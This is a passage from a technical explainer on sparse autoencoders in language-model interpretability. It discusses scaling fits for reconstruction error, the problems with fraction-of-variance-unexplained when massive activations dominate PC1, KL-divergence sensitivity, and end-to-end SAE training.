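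The formula can be evaluated at n = 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, the approximate size of OpenAI's largest SAE. With k = 32, the exponent of the first part is

−0.50 + 0.901 − 0.283 − 2.421 = −2.303

so the reducible error is about 0.10. The irreducible error is exp(−1.615), or about 0.20, and the total is 0.30. This is a calculation from the printed fit, and not a measurement. The axis of the plot that Gao and colleagues give for this fit is labeled from 10,000 to 100,000 latents, so 2²⁴ is a long extrapolation. They also lacked the compute to train their largest SAE to convergence, and therefore left it out of this series. Its actual error may well have been higher than the formula gives for its size.

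At k = 32, doubling the number of latents reduces the first part by about 11%, so halving that part takes about 71 times as many latents. At k = 512, it takes only about 12 times as many. Adding latents therefore reduces the first part by a larger fraction when more latents can be active at once.

The irreducible part is not a strict lower limit on error, since an SAE with enough latents could in principle reach zero error, like the lookup table described earlier. It falls only from 0.20 to 0.16 as k rises from 32 to 512, but a curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to SAEs trained with limited compute levels off at 0.09. They had not been sure that an irreducible term should exist, but including one made their fits much better. They suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise, which extra latents would reduce so slowly that it would look much like a fixed floor over the sizes they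 tested.

### 98.2% of the loss, or 10% of the compute

Gao and colleagues measured how much reconstructions from their largest SAE worsened GPT-4's predictions. By the usual formula, the SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, but the loss with reconstructions was what they would expect from a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Both figures describe the same increase in loss, but the first measures it relative to the much larger increase from setting the residual stream to zero. With zeros at every token, the model's predictions can't depend on the text. If the normal loss is 2.0 and the loss with zeros is 12.0, an SAE that recovers 98.2% has a loss of 2.18. Language models improve slowly as training compute grows, so an increase of 0.18 can be equivalent to a large cut in compute.

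Bricken and colleagues used a milder baseline. With the MLP deleted, their one-layer model could still use attention and the direct path from each token's embedding to the output. Their 79% is therefore a share of a much smaller gap, so comparing it with 98.2% is a poor way to judge the quality of the two SAEs.

The compute comparison is easier to interpret because it measures the damaged model against a real alternative, a weaker model trained in the normal way. The informal test in which a transformer with a small MLP matched the 2023 SAEs uses a similar idea. But the compute comparison requires a series of models trained in the same way with different amounts of compute, which few outsiders have for a commercial model. Also, because loss falls so slowly with compute, small differences in loss produce large differences in the reported figure.

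### Comparing the laboratories

In Anthropic's April 2024 table, an SAE on the residual stream of a four-layer model has 131,072 latents, an L0 of 33 and a normalized MSE of 0.163. For the same number of latents and k = 32, OpenAI's formula gives about 0.42 on GPT-4. Although the two cases have nearly the same sparsity, the difference in normalized MSE alone does not show that Anthropic's SAE was more than twice as accurate.

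Differences between the models could explain most of that gap. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family need more latents to reach the same normalized MSE at k = 32, and a four-layer transformer is much smaller than GPT-4. The preprocessing also differs. OpenAI's gives every token equal weight, while Anthropic rescales all activations by one constant, so activations with larger norms have more influence on the score. Anthropic's baseline is also unknown. The 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet has the same problems, and its L0 is known only to be below 300.

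Comparing SAEs fairly requires training them on the same activations and scoring them with the same formula at the same L0. Gao and colleagues did this for several designs with 32,768 latents each. At a given L0, TopK had a lower normalized MSE than the ReLU design from Anthropic's 2023 work, and about the same as Gated SAEs, which choose the active latents separately from estimating their strengths.

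## Why a low FVU does not show that behaviour is preserved

Even in a fair comparison at equal L0, FVU measures only the size of an SAE's errors, while their effect on the model's output also depends on their direction. An SAE can therefore have a low FVU and still change the model's behaviour substantially, either because one direction dominates the variance or because the model is much more sensitive to some directions than to others.

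### When one direction dominates the variance

In many language models, a few tokens, often including the first one in a text, have extremely large activations in a handful of dimensions. These massive activations turn the tokens into attention sinks, which receive much of the attention from other tokens largely regardless of content. A few such tokens can put nearly all of the variance along the first principal component (PC1).

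FVU is a weighted average over perpendicular axes, and one of those axes can be PC1. Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan, in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, call everything outside PC1 "content". If w₁ is PC1's share of the variance, then

FVU_total = w₁ FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) FVU_content

When the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, the first term nearly vanishes, and content FVU is about FVU_total / (1 − w₁).

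Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with k = 64 on the middle layers of ten models, using text from Wikipedia. They give these results for nine of them:

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 0.081 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 0.176 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.0103 | 0.149 | 0.159 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 0.108 |
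| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 0.238 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 0.089 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 0.080 |

The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the variance but leave 33% of the content variance unexplained. An SAE that reproduced PC1 exactly and returned the mean in every other direction would explain 99.89% of the variance. Everything else these SAEs learned therefore adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the score.

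Gemma-2-9B has the highest total FVU in the table but the smallest increase in loss. Content FVU predicts the increase little better, since Pythia-70M has the lowest content FVU but the second-largest increase. The rank correlation with the increase in loss, calculated from the table, is −0.08 for total FVU and 0.15 for content FVU. Because the models differ in many other ways, comparing several SAEs on one model is more informative.

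Delisle and Tan made such a comparison by removing PC1 from the activations before training and adding it back to the reconstructions. On Qwen-2.5-7B, content FVU fell from 0.330 to 0.218 and the increase in loss fell by 44%, from 0.115 to 0.065. Explained variance rose by only about 0.01 percentage points. The gains on the other models were much smaller, and the increase in loss fell by 0.6% to 10.6%.

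### Which tokens and which scale

PC1's share of the variance depends partly on which tokens are included. When Delisle and Tan left out the first token of each text, it dropped from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7%, so leaving out the first token does not reduce PC1's dominance in every model.

Among SAEs released by other groups, the median ratio of content FVU to total FVU was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, but only 1.02 to 1.05 for the first Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs on GPT-2. OpenAI's preprocessing, which gives every token's activation the same length, explains the low ratio for its SAEs. For one GPT-2 SAE, the ratio was 1.03 on the normalized activations and 10.9 on the original ones.

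Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for Qwen3 models, had a median ratio of 98.8. Its developers had left activations with extreme lengths out of the training data. Removing about 0.8% of the tokens from the evaluation lowered the total FVU of one SAE at layer 7 from 1.02 to 0.24, but raised that of another at layer 18 from 0.23 to 0.33. The direction depends on how well the SAE reconstructs the few tokens that supply most of the variance.

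### Why content FVU is not a full substitute

Content FVU is not enough on its own, because it leaves out PC1, which the model uses. When Delisle and Tan replaced each activation's PC1 value with the average value, the loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73 in GPT-2 and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Doing the same to random directions changed the loss by about 0.01. An SAE that reconstructed the content perfectly but always output the average PC1 value would have a content FVU of 0, yet it would raise Qwen's loss to 8.44.

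Using a separate average for each position in the text removed nearly all of this damage in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Those models apparently depend much more on PC1 having the right value at each position than on it varying with the words there. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the loss was still 4.44.

Another experiment compares both versions of FVU with the loss on the same model. Whitening rescales the activations before training so that their principal components have roughly equal variance, which stops PC1 from dominating the training loss. Delisle and Tan reversed the rescaling before scoring the reconstructions. Each cell gives the value for the standard SAE and then for the whitened one:

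| Model | Total FVU | Content FVU | Loss with reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0004 → 0.0010 | 0.323 → 0.196 | 2.505 → 2.465 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.0440 → 0.0491 | 0.198 → 0.200 | 3.042 → 3.041 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0043 → 0.0049 | 0.137 → 0.134 | 4.114 → 4.136 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0091 → 0.0095 | 0.221 → 0.218 | 3.196 → 3.202 |

Total FVU rose in all four models, including Qwen-2.5-7B, where it more than doubled while the loss fell. In GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, content FVU fell while the loss rose. The differences in the other three models are small, and the evaluation used only 64 sequences, so they are weaker evidence.

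### The direction of an error

Content FVU still weights directions by their variance, which is a poor guide to how much the model uses them. In GPT-2, the second principal component has at most about 3% of the variance, but replacing it with its average raised the loss by 0.29, more than a third of the increase for the first component.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is a stricter test than loss, which depends only on the probability of the token that comes next. If an SAE leaves that probability at 20% but redistributes the other 80% among the other tokens, the loss does not change, but the KL divergence is above zero.

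KL divergence is zero when the error e is zero and can never be negative. Its slope at that point must therefore be zero, and the leading term for small errors is quadratic:

KL ≈ ½ eᵀFe

The matrix F describes how sensitive the output is to the activation. It equals Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, where p contains the model's next-token probabilities and J gives the effect of each activation dimension on the logits.

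Suppose F = diag(100, 1), so the output is much more sensitive to the first dimension than to the second. An error of (0.1, 0) gives a KL divergence of ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5, and an error of (0, 0.1) gives ½ × 1 × 0.01 = 0.005. Both errors have length 0.1, so they contribute equally to FVU, but the first gives a KL divergence a hundred times as large.

For a whole dataset, take the simple case in which F is the same for every token. If fⱼ is the sensitivity along the j-th axis of F, and sⱼ is the average squared error along it, then

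average KL ≈ ½ (f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + …), while MSE = s₁ + s₂ + …

MSE therefore determines the KL divergence only if the model is equally sensitive to all directions, or if the errors are always spread over the axes in the same proportions.

### SAE errors against random errors

In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors point in harmful directions. For each activation in GPT-2 small, Gurnee compared the SAE's reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the original, so both had the same squared error. In the residual stream, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points. SAE reconstructions also tend to be too short, but changing only the original activation's length to match had almost no effect, so the reconstructions' direction was responsible.

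Gurnee called these errors pathological but noted that the random baseline might be a poor comparison. Activations vary more in some directions than in others, and the model may largely ignore directions in which they hardly vary. The part of a random error that lies in those directions would then have little effect on the output. If the model responded equally to some of the 768 dimensions and ignored the rest, and SAE errors lay entirely in the dimensions it used, a gap of 2.2 to 4.5 times would mean that it used only about 170 to 350 of them.

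Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test with more realistic random errors. Each error pointed along the difference between two activations, which were either real or randomly generated with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Earlier work had used the direction from the original activation to another one, which made the comparison unfair because moving in that direction partly subtracts the original activation, and this is especially damaging.

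With the new baselines, the average KL divergence was generally close to that of the SAE reconstructions. The two were nearly the same at layer 6, but other layers varied considerably. Engels, Smith and Tegmark write in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that the effect "disappears" with such a baseline. That is a stronger conclusion than that of Lee and Heimersheim, who left the differences between layers as an open question.

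The reply answers the criticism that SAE errors are unusually harmful for their size, but FVU still does not measure behaviour. The realistic errors changed the output considerably more than evenly spread random errors of the same length.

Lee and Heimersheim also gradually increased the size of the errors. KL divergence typically stayed low at first and then rose roughly linearly, so the quadratic formula is only a rough guide for errors as large as those of actual SAEs.

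### Structure in the remaining error

SAE errors can be partly predicted from the activations, so they are not just random noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark fitted linear maps from activations to SAE errors, for SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The maps explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the errors, which suggests that SAEs consistently miss whole groups of directions. Larger and smaller SAEs also mostly did badly on the same tokens, so a lower average error does not mean that the difficult tokens are now reconstructed well.

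In middle layers of the Gemma models, the part of the error that the linear map could not predict remained a roughly constant share of the total variance as the number of latents grew at a fixed L0. New SAEs trained on this nonlinear part reached an FVU of about 0.59, compared with 0.54 for SAEs trained on the linear part, and their latents were somewhat harder to interpret. The nonlinear part may therefore contain fewer directions that a larger SAE could still learn.

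But both parts affected the model's predictions. When Engels, Smith and Tegmark added either part back to the reconstructions at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the loss improved roughly in proportion to that part's size, with perhaps slightly more improvement from the linear part. This result favors FVU, because the relationship between error size and loss was similar for both parts despite their different structure.

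### When MSE does predict downstream loss

Gao and colleagues provide the best evidence that squared error tracks behaviour. When they kept L0 fixed and varied only the number of latents, MSE had a clean power-law relationship with both KL divergence and the increase in loss. So if two SAEs have the same design and L0, the one with the lower MSE will probably preserve the model's output better.

The sensitivity formula may explain this. SAEs of the same design probably spread their errors over directions in similar proportions, so a larger SAE reduces the error along every axis. If each sⱼ shrinks by the same factor, KL divergence falls in proportion to MSE.

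SAEs with different designs can have the same MSE but increase the language model's loss by different amounts. With 128 active latents and the same MSE, TopK SAEs increased the loss less than SAEs with other activation functions. Comparing them by MSE alone would have understated the advantage of TopK.

MSE and downstream loss can also change by different amounts when k changes after training. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with one value of k and then allowed a different number of latents to be active. Activating slightly more latents than in training still lowered the MSE, but activating many more made it substantially worse, with a milder effect on downstream loss. The extra error was apparently largely in directions to which the model was less sensitive.

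Their MSE is also computed on normalized activations, and PC1 has little influence on these in the GPT-2 SAE that Delisle and Tan examined. The power law therefore doesn't show that total FVU on raw activations would behave as well.

### Training for the output instead

If squared error is only a proxy for behaviour, one could train an SAE on behaviour directly. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) did this on GPT-2 small in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. Their end-to-end SAEs minimize the KL divergence between the model's normal output and its output when the reconstruction replaces the original activation, plus the usual sparsity penalty. The training loss does not compare the two activations.

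At the same L0, these SAEs increased the loss less than 45% as much as standard SAEs did. In another comparison, an end-to-end SAE with an L0 of 27.5 matched the loss of a standard one with an L0 of 69.4, but its reconstruction errors were much larger at every later layer. Lee and Heimersheim found that moving an activation in the direction of such an SAE's error keeps KL divergence low up to a distance of about 50. For comparison, two unrelated activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. An SAE can therefore have a poor FVU and still preserve the output well.

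A good downstream loss is not enough reason to prefer the end-to-end SAE, because large errors at later layers suggest that the model reaches a similar output through different computations. For example, the reconstruction might exploit a computation that the model normally uses for something else. Someone who wants to know how the model works would then be studying the wrong computation.

Braun and colleagues therefore trained a third kind of SAE, which also minimizes squared error at the later layers. It increased the loss by 0.125 with an L0 of 36.8, while the standard SAE increased it by 0.145 with an L0 of 69.4. Its errors in the last layers were about as small as the standard SAE's, but its reconstruction at the original layer was still worse. This seems the better compromise, since it penalizes errors that change later computation but allows those that don't. Training either kind of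 end-to-end SAE took 2 to 3.5 times as long as training a standard one.

### Whether the latents are useful

An SAE can preserve behaviour without finding useful latents, and neither FVU nor downstream loss can establish whether its latents are useful. Suppose an activation has a length of 10 along PC1. One latent that points along PC1 can reconstruct it exactly with a strength of 10. So can two latents at 60 degrees to PC1 on opposite sides, each with a strength of 10, because their sideways components cancel. There are infinitely many such pairs, and all give zero error.

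Deleting one latent of such a pair leaves a sideways component of 8.7 uncancelled. The latent then looks very important to the model, although its direction is largely due to chance in training. Delisle and Tan found this pattern in GPT-2. Of the 50 latents whose deletion raised the loss most, only about 6% had a close match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with 46% of all latents.

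Adding a penalty on the latents' strengths raised the top 50 latents' figure to 95%. Total FVU stayed at 0.0048 and L0 fell only from 64.0 to 63.5, so the usual scores barely reflected the change.

The same latents also affected attempts to control the model. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan tried to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are" by editing five latents from the top 50. The edits never worked with the original top 50, but worked in 32% of cases when latents partly aligned with PC1 were excluded from the ranking. The SAE and its FVU were the same in both tests.

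Better reconstruction does not guarantee better results on other tasks either. On Qwen-2.5-7B, bypassing PC1 reduced content FVU by a third, but classifiers that used 20 of the SAE's latents to label texts improved by only 0.4 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. According to Delisle and Tan, the 2025 SAEBench paper found that a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably improve concept detection, the separation of concepts or automated interpretability. They also cite Saraswatula and Klindt (2025), who found that whitening made small sets of latents better at detecting concepts but worsened reconstruction.

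These tasks are also imperfect measures. Delisle and Tan report that Chanin found noise in SAE benchmarks, and that several of the benchmarks' metrics did not track how well SAEs recovered features when the true features were known. A small gain on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an SAE with a higher FVU has found better latents.
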